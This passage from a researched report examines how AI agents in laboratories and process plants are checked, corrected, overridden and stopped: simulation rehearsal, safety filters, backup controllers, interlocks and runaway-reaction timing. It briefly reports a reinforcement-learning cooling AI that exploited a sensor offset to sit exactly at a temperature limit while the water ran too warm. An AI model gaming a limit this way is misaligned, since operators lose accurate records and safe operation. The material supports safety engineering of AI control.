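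The accuracy of the prediction is also limited by the model of the reaction. Under the framework, simulations of well-known chemistry should be accurate enough for autonomous operation with a safety margin, but new reactions call for cautious assumptions until someone has measured how they behave. This restricts the testing of new reactions, which is one of the main reasons to build a self-driving laboratory.

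### Rehearsing a procedure

Some published systems already require a rehearsal. In *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, language models wrote protocols for a group of robots that pipette, seal, heat and read plates. Ordinary software first checked that each command named an existing robot, an action it could perform and the right arguments. The whole protocol then ran in a physics simulation to detect collisions, missing plates and positions beyond a robot's reach.

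Five of the six models wrote a first PCR protocol that inserted plates into the heating machine and the plate reader without opening them first. Each command was valid on its own, and only the order was wrong. The simulation detected the collisions, and the models fixed them within two or three runs. In a separate test, the researchers turned the simulation off and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review its own work on a harder protocol. It found that two plates would end up in the same place, but then approved a version that still pushed plates into closed machines. These were 2025 models, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but the simulation caught errors that one model's own review had missed.

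The simulation also missed an error by the weakest model, whose protocol passed every check but never peeled the seal off the plate before reading it. The robots could have run the protocol without a collision, but the reading would have been wrong. A researcher spotted the missing step. Hsu and colleagues don't simulate liquids, chemical reactions or biology, so a person reviews each protocol after it passes. The team also ran a PCR protocol on the real robots from start to finish. The test wells showed the expected signal, the control wells didn't, and the values were consistent with those from a scientist working by hand.

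VERID tracks the liquids in more detail. Its twin records what every container holds, how high the liquid stands and which pipette tips remain. Before a group of commands runs, the software copies the current state and tries the commands on the copy. In one experiment, an agent's command would have lowered eight tips into a trough together. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the software rejected the command. The agent switched to seven tips. A general limit on how far the tips may descend could easily have missed this error, because it depended on the particular container.

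The twin also helped the agent recover from a fault. When communication failed while the agent was diluting the last of four dyes, the stored state let it continue from that point without repeating the first three. When samples are scarce, being able to resume could matter as much as preventing the fault.

A trapped-ion system from Duke University and the University of Maryland uses the same principle, since an agent's script needs authorization from an operator or from a simulated run within preset bounds, according to QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*

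Rehearsing a command in a process plant requires predicting how the plant will respond over time. Vyas and Mercangöz compared several ways of checking an agent's actions in 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. With no agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Agents using three of the four language models cut this to between five and eight when their actions were checked. The benefit of checking was clearest for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose agent had 13 stops with no check and seven when fixed rules screened its actions. Under these rules, an action had to be supported by the evidence, within the agent's authority and consistent with operating procedures. When a language model judged the actions instead, the agent had 15 stops.

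No check could have prevented every plant stop. In four cases where the condenser lost cooling, the researchers found no single available action that would have kept the plant running. A check can also be too strict and reject an action that would have helped, so the study counted plant stops and lost production as well as rejected commands.

These results probably overstate how well the digital twin would work in a real plant. The test plant was itself a simulation and the twin used the same model, so its predictions contained no modeling error. The simulation also paused while the agent decided and the software checked. In a real plant the fault would keep developing, and a slow test on the twin could approve an action that was no longer right.

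### Foam, drift and wrong labels

A simulation covers only what someone has put into the model. Real laboratories have foam, drifting sensors and mislabeled bottles, so a successful simulation could give people false confidence. The published results on liquids largely support this objection.

VERID provides the best evidence because it measured the physical results of a protocol that had passed simulation. An agent ran a series of 11 dilutions, each meant to halve the concentration of dye. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the dye only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold. At a constant 1.45-fold, the final well would have had about 34 times the intended concentration. The agent suspected poor mixing, and an operator found the cause on video. The pipette tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried forward almost 70% of the dye instead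 of 50%. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well and were partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth of the liquid brought the dilution to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step.

In another experiment, concentrated dye clung to the inside walls of seven tips and later washed into the wells. This added about 4.9 microliters to a 12-microliter transfer, or 41%. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, which made it look faulty. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the apparent fault move to that tip. The movement had correctly passed the simulation because the robot could make it, but the simulation did not model the film of dye.

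These rehearsals would probably miss foam too. Hsu and colleagues don't simulate liquid behavior, and VERID mainly tracks volumes, so neither would be likely to catch the repeated pipetting that made Genentech's bubbles worse. Simulations can also mispredict pouring. *MATTERIX* (2026), a digital twin for chemistry laboratories, reports 90% success when a real robot poured liquids, but the amounts differed from the simulation because of the starting volumes, small differences in the beakers and the behavior of the liquid itself. Errors in camera calibration and in the estimated positions of objects were among the reasons the robot failed to pick up or place them.

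Laboratories can learn from these failures. In a later VERID experiment, an agent identifying dye mixtures wrote down what it learned, including that very small transfers were unreliable. A second agent received these notes, and its final error was less than a fifth of the first agent's. The two agents had different mixtures, so the notes may not explain all of the improvement. The notes also covered only problems that someone had already encountered.

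There is less evidence about drift. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), which describes a liquid-handling robot with a digital twin, treats as open questions how to represent room conditions and when to correct a measurement, recalibrate or pause. *Safe-SDL* recommends comparing each prediction with the real result and restricting operations when the two keep diverging. This should catch gradual drift, but only after some real runs have gone wrong.

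A wrong label is even harder to catch, because the twin and the command usually rely on the same record. A more detailed simulation would still model the wrong substance. *Safe-SDL* lists incompatible mixtures caused by misidentified materials among the incidents reported from self-driving laboratories, but doesn't say how many there were. It also describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. Mass spectrometry couldn't tell the two apart, so the system recorded a success and went on to the next reactions, which produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR spectroscopy, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure.

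## When can an unsafe command be corrected instead of refused?

Refusing an unsafe command works well when nothing gets worse while the agent chooses another. If software refuses to dispense a reagent, the reagent stays in its tube and the agent can try again. But if a tank is filling too fast and the software refuses an unsafe valve position, the valve stays where it was and the tank keeps filling. Control engineers have therefore built systems that replace an unsafe command with a safe one, which is a form of trusted editing, although they have other names for it.

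The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes systems in which a primary controller, which can be a person, a conventional program or an AI, proposes a command. A separate mechanism lets the command through if it is safe, and otherwise changes or replaces it. Engineers can verify this mechanism on its own, and they don't have to repeat the work when the primary controller changes. This is useful when the controller is a language model, because developers replace those often. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller and don't offer the mechanism as a substitute for that confidence.

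### Clamps and rate limits

The simplest correction is a clamp, which replaces a value outside a permitted range with the nearest end of the range. If a heater's range is 20 to 80 °C and an agent requests 95 °C, the clamp sets it to 80 °C. A clamp is very dependable because it needs no information about what the equipment is doing, but 80 °C may still be far too hot for the solvent in the flask.

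A rate limit restricts how quickly a value can change. With a limit of half a degree per minute, a change from 80 to 95 °C takes half an hour. The final temperature is the same, but someone has time to notice a problem. Rate limits also protect machinery. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a language model that proposes new settings for machines that process long sheets of material. Every proposal must first pass tests in simulation, including one that checks whether the motor torque would change abruptly enough to damage an actuator. The system rejects proposals that fail, whereas a rate limiter would slow the change down.

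A rate limit can be dangerous because it slows good commands too. An overheating reactor may need its heater off immediately, so a limit on heating shouldn't automatically apply to cooling.

### The nearest safe command

Better corrections take account of the equipment's state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The safe region therefore has to include only states from which the car can still stop.

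A safety filter keeps a system inside its safe region while changing the proposed command as little as possible. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed an influential version of this method. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

choose *u* to minimize ‖*u* − *p*‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

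- *p* is the command that the agent or other primary controller proposes.
- *u* is the command that the filter sends, which must be one the equipment can carry out.
- ‖*u* − *p*‖ is the distance between the two commands.
- *x* is the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- *h*(*x*) is the safety margin, called a control barrier function. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside.
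- d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, which depends on *u*.
- α is a positive number that sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of shrinkage approaches zero as the margin does, so the system can't cross the edge. With a smaller α, the filter intervenes farther from the edge and more gently. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that the general theory allows a curve in place of α*h*(*x*), but that engineers often use a multiple like this one.

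To apply the formula to the car, let *d* be its distance from the wall and *v* its speed toward it. The command *u* is the acceleration, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), in units chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A car that brakes fully from speed *v* travels *v*²/2 before it stops. The tutorial's safety margin, rewritten in terms of *d*, is *h* = 2*d* − *v*², which is zero when the car has exactly enough room to stop.

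The distance falls at a rate of *v* and the speed changes at a rate of *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −2*v*(1 + *u*). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow:

*u* ≤ −1 + α*h*/(2*v*)

Suppose that α is 0.5, the car's speed is 2 and a faulty controller proposes full acceleration. These illustrative numbers give the following results at different distances from the wall:

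| Distance | Margin *h* | Highest safe *u* | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1 | Passes full acceleration unchanged |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | Makes the car coast |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | Brakes at half strength |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | Brakes fully |
| 1 | −2 | −1.25 | Has no solution, because the brakes are too weak |

A clamp that kept *u* between −1 and 1 would have passed full acceleration in every row. If the filter runs from the start and its model of the car is correct, the car should never reach the situation in the last row.

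*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, presents this kind of filter as the core mechanism for adjusting a model's commands before they reach the actuators. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for industrial equipment in which engineers adjust one parameter to set how aggressively it intervenes.

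### Handing over to a simpler controller

A suitable *h* can be very hard to find for a complicated system. The Simplex architecture instead switches to a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the basic rule. The software predicts the state that a proposed command would produce one step later. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged, and if not, the backup controller's command replaces it. "Safe" here has to mean that the backup controller could still keep the system within its safety limits from that state onward.

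*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a process-control architecture that was then about 20 years old. Its backup controller can be much less efficient than the primary one. For example, the backup might hold a vessel at a steady level but waste a lot of steam.

In one success of this approach, the primary controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and shouted over the radio three times, but could not control the jet. At about the third shout, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

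Engineers also have to decide when the backup should return control. If it does so as soon as the state is safe, the primary controller may head straight back to the edge of the safe region, and the rapid switching can wear out actuators. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until a stated condition holds, such as a person's approval. The backup may also take over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that this happens with some approximations of the safe region that take little computation, because they are conservative. Unnecessary takeovers can make people abandon a safeguard. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off.

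### Cooling Google's data centers

Google put an AI in direct control of data-center cooling in 2018, with fallback arrangements much like those of Simplex. Two years earlier, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had built a system that only made recommendations. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the savings were possible without that work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which every five minutes received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best permitted ones to the data center.

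Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the AI that controlled cooling in a Google data center. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and software checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data center's own control system then checked them again. If the AI still broke a limit, control moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the ordinary on-site rules at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the mechanisms intervened, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

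*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project in which a similar AI cooled two commercial facilities. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use. Each building's management system ran its own safety checks and could modify the AI's command before passing it on, which is trusted editing in the strict sense. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the conditions they produced. When the limits conflicted and ruled out every command, control went back to the building's old rules. Engineers and facility managers had to work out which limits were necessary. The AI cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at the two sites.

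Some evidence suggests that correcting commands helps with data center cooling. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews work in which an AI first learned by imitation and software then corrected its actions. The combination produced far fewer temperature violations than relying on penalties during training, though the imitation may account for part of the improvement. The same review finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report of 14–21% energy savings in a working data center, but the Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures aren't always comparable between sites. Google doesn't appear to have published a recent update on its system.

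### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

For 35 days in early 2022, an AI supplied by the automation company Yokogawa controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant owned by JSR. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. Rain and snow disrupted the column, and conventional automation couldn't cope. Before the AI took over, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

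According to Yokogawa's original account of the preparations (2022), the AI learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then checked its behavior against past and live data. The plant's interlocks stayed in place, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Control Global adds that operators spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. Once the AI had direct control, fixed rules still limited its commands, and operators could stop it at any time.

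The test ended without a manual takeover or a substandard product. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from nervous operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. These movements worked, so changing every unfamiliar command to a familiar one would have made the AI less useful without making the plant safer.

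The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and that the same model still worked after changes to the plant. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years without model-related problems, according to an ENEOS manager, who stressed that the AI was "never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa has since installed several such AI agents at a Saudi Aramco gas plant (Yokogawa, 2025). In early results, the plant's use of steam and amine, the chemical that removes acid gases, fell by 10–15%, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

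This is a long record, but it comes almost entirely from the companies involved, and none of the accounts includes how often a limit or interlock had to act. If the AI never came near a limit, its success is little evidence that the safeguards work. Conventional automation had never managed these two valves, so stopping the AI presumably means going back to manual control, which operators may get worse at after years without practice.

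Neither Google's AI nor Yokogawa's was a language model. Each did one narrow job for months or years, so engineers had time to learn how it behaved and refine its limits. A laboratory agent may get a new experiment every day, which would leave engineers less time to do this for each one.

### When corrections fail

A correction can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. If the car's brakes have lost half their strength, it needs a distance of 4 to stop from a speed of 2. At a distance of 3, the filter still calculates a positive margin and orders less than full braking, although even full braking could no longer keep the car from hitting the wall. A reactor with a partly blocked cooling coil has much the same problem. Some filters, such as that of Wabersich and colleagues,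 allow for disturbances, but only if their maximum size is known.

The filter also needs accurate measurements. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck, had readings that jumped, or used different units from the limits. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than a nearby sensor on the main water supply. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F on the main sensor, exactly the limit. This was a clever adjustment if the main sensor was right, but otherwise the water was too warm and the software recorded no violation. Laboratories often have a worse problem because nobody measures the mixture's composition.

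Finally, an unsafe command can be corrected only if the actuators can carry out a safe one. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a filter's optimization problem has no solution because the safety condition conflicts with the actuators' limits. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant had a similar problem when its condenser lost cooling.

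For some hazards, the nearest safe command is to do nothing. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into software monitors, such as one that enforces a rule against mixing anything with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. If an agent tries to combine it with hydrochloric acid, the monitor blocks the transfer. Reducing the volume of acid would not make the command safe, because the mixture would still release chlorine gas.

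### Safe for the equipment, wrong for the experiment

A correction can protect the equipment and still ruin the experiment. Suppose an agent plans to test four doses of a drug solution, 20, 40, 60 and 80 microliters, and a later step tops every well up to the same volume. A clamp at 50 microliters reduces the last two doses to 50. Nothing overflows, but those two wells now hold the same dose, so the dose-response curve flattens as if the drug had reached its maximum effect. An agent that didn't know about the clamp could easily discard the plate and lower the doses, as the Carnegie Mellon agent did, but this time for no good reason.

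Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mainly prevent collisions and keep the car on the road. A command can pass these filters and still leave the car unable to reach its next checkpoint within its remaining budget.

How much an edit matters depends on what the experiment measures. Slowing a robot arm usually just makes a plate arrive later, which is harmless unless the reaction is timed. Changing a dose, a temperature or an incubation time changes the experiment itself. A scientist may still be able to use the result, but only with a record of what the equipment did. With the true doses, the four wells above give three valid points and a repeat. If the log shows only the doses the agent requested, the data are misleading and a scientist reading them has no way to tell.

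When a command is corrected, the record needs to include the original command, the edited one and the reason for the change, and the agent needs to receive this information before it plans its next step. Similarly, the F-16 system was required to notify the pilot when a recovery started and ended, and to record data about each one.

The trapped-ion system from Duke and Maryland blocks any script with a value outside the preset bounds instead of correcting it (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*). Each authorization covers the exact contents of one command, so a changed command would need a new authorization. The system records every decision in a log that allows additions but no changes. Wang and colleagues leave it to the agent and the operators to judge whether an experiment makes sense.

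There appears to be no published trial that edited a language model's laboratory commands and measured the effect on safety or on the results. The closest work is on robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which barrier functions slightly modify a robot's commands while preserving the task's purpose. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, cites work in which such filters ran inside a language model's planning loop without reducing task completion. These results probably apply well to moving a plate around an obstacle. They are much weaker evidence for changing what goes into the wells, since a robot can finish filling them and still spoil the data.

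For now, the laboratory systems with published results mostly refuse unsafe commands. Refusing takes longer than correcting a command automatically, but it keeps the agent's plan consistent with what the equipment does. If a reaction is already overheating, the agent may not get a second attempt, so an imperfect correction can be much better than a refusal.

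## What can stop a physical process once it has started?

A safeguard that monitors a running process has to detect a problem, select a response and carry it out while that can still prevent or reduce the harm.

Engineers call the time available the process safety time. It runs from a failure to the resulting hazardous event if no safeguard acts. The Siemens manual *Configuring the safety program* gives a plainer version, which is roughly how long operators could leave a process to its own devices before it became dangerous. A safeguard is fast enough if:

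time to trip + sensing + deciding + acting + process response < process safety time

The time to trip is how long the process takes to reach the level that triggers the safeguard. Sensing is the delay before the instrument registers that level. Deciding is the time the logic, agent or person needs, and acting is the time a valve or motor takes to move. The process then needs time to respond. For example, a hot vessel doesn't cool the moment cold water reaches it.

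Even specialists get this calculation wrong. A member of the committee for IEC 61511, the international standard on safety instrumented systems in process plants, said on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (2025) that people often misuse the term "process safety time". The committee was drafting a new term, "maximum equipment response time", because the old one only partly helps engineers work out how fast their equipment must respond.

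### A worked example from a refinery

Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, calculates how long a safeguard has to act in a steam system at a British refinery. The system cools steam to 230 °C by spraying water into it before sending it into older pipes with a design limit of 280 °C. If all the spray water fails, the steam heats up quickly and the pipe walls more slowly. In a simulation, the steam reached the 400 °C trip point after 3 minutes 47 seconds, and the pipe wall reached its limit after 5 minutes 6 seconds. The safeguard therefore has 79 seconds from the trip point to close an 18-inch valve.

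The table below adds up the delays for the automatic trip. The last column hypothetically assumes that a language-model agent decides instead. Its decision time comes from *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which timed agents responding to faults in a simulated chemical reactor. Runs averaged 43 seconds with one model and 52 with the other.

| Stage | Automatic trip (seconds) | Agent decides (seconds) |
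|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches the trip point | 227 | 227 |
| Sensor responds | 5–40 | 5–40 |
| Logic or agent decides | 0.5–1.5 | 43–52 |
| Signal travels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valve closes | 9–18 | 9–18 |
| Total | 242–287 | 285–338 |
| Process safety time | 306 | 306 |

The automatic trip finishes with at least 19 seconds to spare. The agent could finish 21 seconds early or 32 seconds late, depending mostly on the temperature sensor. These figures don't include the time the process takes to respond, which should be short here because closing the valve cuts off the hot steam.

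Engineers have to plan for the slowest response time in each range, and components get slower with age. Guidance from InstMC, a British professional body for measurement and control, uses the response times expected at the end of each component's service life. If the 18-second valve slowed by 3% of its original time each year, it would take over 23 seconds after a decade and use up more than a quarter of the spare time.

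### How fast agents respond

An agent could do better by starting earlier, and the refinery's design shows how it might do so safely. When only the high-pressure spray water fails, the steam passes 280 °C after 44 seconds. The safety system then starts a five-minute timer, which gives the ordinary controls time to recover by adding water from another supply. If they fail, the automatic trip still has 72 seconds to act. The delay is worthwhile because, as Gould explains, restarting after an unnecessary shutdown can take several shifts. An agent that needs 52 seconds could try several times within those five minutes, and the trip would still be there if every attempt failed.

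Vyas and colleagues use a similar arrangement. Their agents test each plan in simulation, and a safety system takes over if they find no acceptable plan in time. In 30 reactor runs per model, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in 28 and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded four times in ten. Both are small, older models, and current models would probably make better choices. But Vyas and colleagues rule out this approach for safety-critical systems that need a response within milliseconds.

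Faster models would solve only part of the timing problem. A model call in these tests took about two or three seconds on average, and much of the remaining time went into fetching plant data, simulating plans and checking them. In the later study by Vyas and Mercangöz, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes that GPT-5 nano's agent spent on decisions with a digital twin. Average decision times in that study ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano with no check to 405 seconds for Mistral 7B with the twin.

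In the same study, the time available to respond depended on the fault. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed, the simulated plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave 4.9 minutes for a decision. An 8-second decision would come well before the plant stopped, but a 405-second one would come nearly two minutes after. The study didn't test this directly, because it paused the plant during decisions. A gradually failing gas vent took 8.5 minutes to detect, but the plant could run for almost three hours before stopping.

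An agent can also shorten the available time by making things worse. When a drum in the simulated plant leaked, an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened.

Timings from simulations may also be optimistic. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) found that a model's responses were slower and more variable on physical equipment than on a digital twin, mainly because of conflicting information when the software asked the model to try again. Most developers also don't need their agents to respond quickly. In the survey *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the most common limit on an agent's response time was in minutes, and 17% of respondents had set no limit. Such response times are fine for checking insurance details, but for process plants, *A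 Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a split in which a language model supervises slowly and conventional controllers handle anything fast.

Laboratories have begun to build monitors for experiments in progress. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes rules for how readings must behave over time and applies them during long waits as well as active steps. Such a rule might require a flask to return below 60 °C within five minutes. *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories* (2025) uses a model to check camera images for anomalies after each step of a procedure. The cameras of Munguia-Galeano and colleagues detect fires and accidents only once they have begun, so the alarm can limit the harm but can't prevent it.

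### Alarms, interlocks and emergency stops

Four kinds of safeguard can intervene while a process runs, and people sometimes confuse them.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A reading passes a limit | A person gets a warning | The person responds too late |
| Interlock | A stated condition is not met | The equipment stops or can't start | The condition doesn't cover the hazard |
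| Safety instrumented system | A reading passes a trip point | Separate sensors, logic and valves bring the process to a safe state | A valve sticks or the trip comes too late |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | The machine stops | Nobody sees the danger in time |

Process plants layer these safeguards in a deliberate order. Ordinary control corrects small deviations. If that fails, an alarm alerts an operator, and if the operator doesn't fix the problem, an automatic trip follows. As a last resort, a relief valve releases excess pressure. Gould stresses that the safety instrumented system, which carries out the trip, must share no sensors, logic or valves with ordinary control. Otherwise one broken sensor could both cause a problem and hide it from the safety system.

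The simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. Acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant, whereas an interlock overrides the agent's commands and stays active until someone requests a reset, which works only once the reading is back within a safe range. The agent can't change an interlock's trip point or bypass it. But an interlock can't repair equipment. In one fault, the interlock could order a gas vent to open fully, but the damaged vent would open only to 20%.

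An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger, so it is a poor main safeguard for equipment that runs overnight. It may also stop less than people expect. The untested emergency stop in the Toronto campaign, for example, covers only new injections.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

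- Category 0 cuts power to the machine's actuators immediately, and the machine coasts or falls to rest.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0, which immediately cuts power, is the simplest and relies on the least equipment working, but it is the wrong choice if the machine needs power to stay safe. A robot arm without brakes drops when its motors lose power, and an electromagnetic gripper releases whatever it is holding. A centrifuge that uses its motor to slow down will spin for longer without it. Category 1 avoids some of these problems by cutting power only after the movement has ended. Category 2 suits an arm that must hold a load, as long as something monitors that the arm stays still.

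The right way to stop a machine depends on which state is safe for it. PLCnext's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)*, a guide for automation engineers, lists standstill, limited speed and a motor that exerts no torque as possible safe states. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* points out that stopping a motor is usually safe, but not on an airplane in flight.

The safe state can even vary within one chemical plant. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, high pressure in the distillation column triggers an interlock that shuts off the feed and steam and fully opens the cooling water. When the reactor's pressure first gets too high, another interlock stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed on. The reaction and the incoming liquid both absorb heat, so cutting the feed would remove a source of cooling.

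Shutting down a process partway through can lead to an accident, as it did near Seveso, Italy, in July 1976. According to *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (Salim and Sharratt, 2019), workers interrupted a batch because the law required the plant to close for the weekend. They turned off the steam and the stirrer. Heat left in the reactor's jacket warmed the top layer of the liquid until it began to decompose slowly, releasing more heat. Stirring would probably have spread the heat through the cooler liquid below. After seven hours the reaction ran away, and about six tonnes of material escaped over 18 square kilometers, including roughly a kilogram of a highly toxic dioxin. The workers had no sign of danger when they left, because nobody knew about the slow reactions that caused the accident.

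### Why stopping the feed may not stop a reaction

A reaction that releases heat can run away because the heat speeds it up. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's safety regulator, gives the rule of thumb that the rate of heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise. Heat removal increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. Suppose coolant at 60 °C removes heat from a mixture at 80 °C as fast as the reaction produces it. If the mixture reaches 90 °C, the coolant removes 1.5 times as much heat, but the reaction produces twice as much. At 110 °C, the coolant removes 2.5 times as much and the reaction produces eight times as much.

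Stopping the feed prevents more material from entering the vessel, but anything already there can still react. If an agent adds a reagent faster than it reacts, the unreacted part accumulates. This often happens when the mixture is too cold, so a monitor that checks only for overheating won't detect the problem until the accumulated material starts to react all at once.

Two quantities describe how bad this could be. The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would heat up if it reacted completely and no heat escaped:

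Δ*T* = *Q* / *c*

Here *Q* is the heat released per kilogram of mixture and *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. The other quantity is the highest temperature the intended reaction could reach if cooling failed:

*T*max = *T*process + *X* × Δ*T*

*X* is the fraction of the material that has accumulated without reacting.

Salim and Sharratt's severity scale matches a release of 400 kJ per kilogram with a rise of 200 °C, which implies a *c* of 2 kJ per kilogram per degree. It rates rises of 200 to 400 °C as critical and anything larger as catastrophic. If a mixture that releases 400 kJ per kilogram runs at 80 °C and loses its cooling before any of it has reacted, it could reach 280 °C. With a quarter unreacted it could reach 130 °C, and with only 5% unreacted it would stop at 90 °C. Stopping the feed is therefore an effective safeguard in the last case but may be useless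 in the first. The slow addition in *Safe-SDL*'s catalyst example is safer for the same reason, provided the reaction keeps pace with the addition.

The maximum temperature matters most if it is high enough to start a second reaction, often a decomposition that releases gas. Engineers estimate how long the second reaction would take to reach its fastest rate without cooling:

time to maximum rate = *c* *R* *T*² / (*q* *E*)

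*T* is the starting temperature in kelvin, *q* is the rate of heat release per kilogram at that temperature, *E* is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heating speeds up the reaction, and *R* is the gas constant. For example, a decomposition that releases 10 watts per kilogram at 130 °C, with an activation energy of 100 kJ per mole and the same *c* as before, would peak after about 45 minutes. Starting 10 °C hotter would roughly halve that time. Salim and Sharratt put anything under an hour in their most dangerous band, because people have little time for emergency measures.

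Their "time of no return" comes earlier still. After that point, the reaction produces heat faster than the normal cooling can remove it, so restoring the cooling no longer helps. HSE lists other measures for such cases, including emergency cooling, chemicals that slow the reaction, adding a cold liquid to quench it, and pressure relief. An agent can't improvise these measures, so a plant has to install them in advance and check that they would act in time.

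### T2 Laboratories

On December 19, 2007, an explosion destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. It killed four employees and injured 32 people, most of them workers at nearby businesses. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the company was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem, and the reactor burst ten minutes later.

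The main missing safeguard was backup cooling. City water reached the reactor's jacket through one valve and one pipe, and the operator had no immediate access to the other water stored on site. The investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, though they couldn't establish which part had failed. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe, mineral scale in the jacket or a faulty temperature reading could each have caused it. The operating procedures gave no instructions for a loss of cooling, although an earlier version had.

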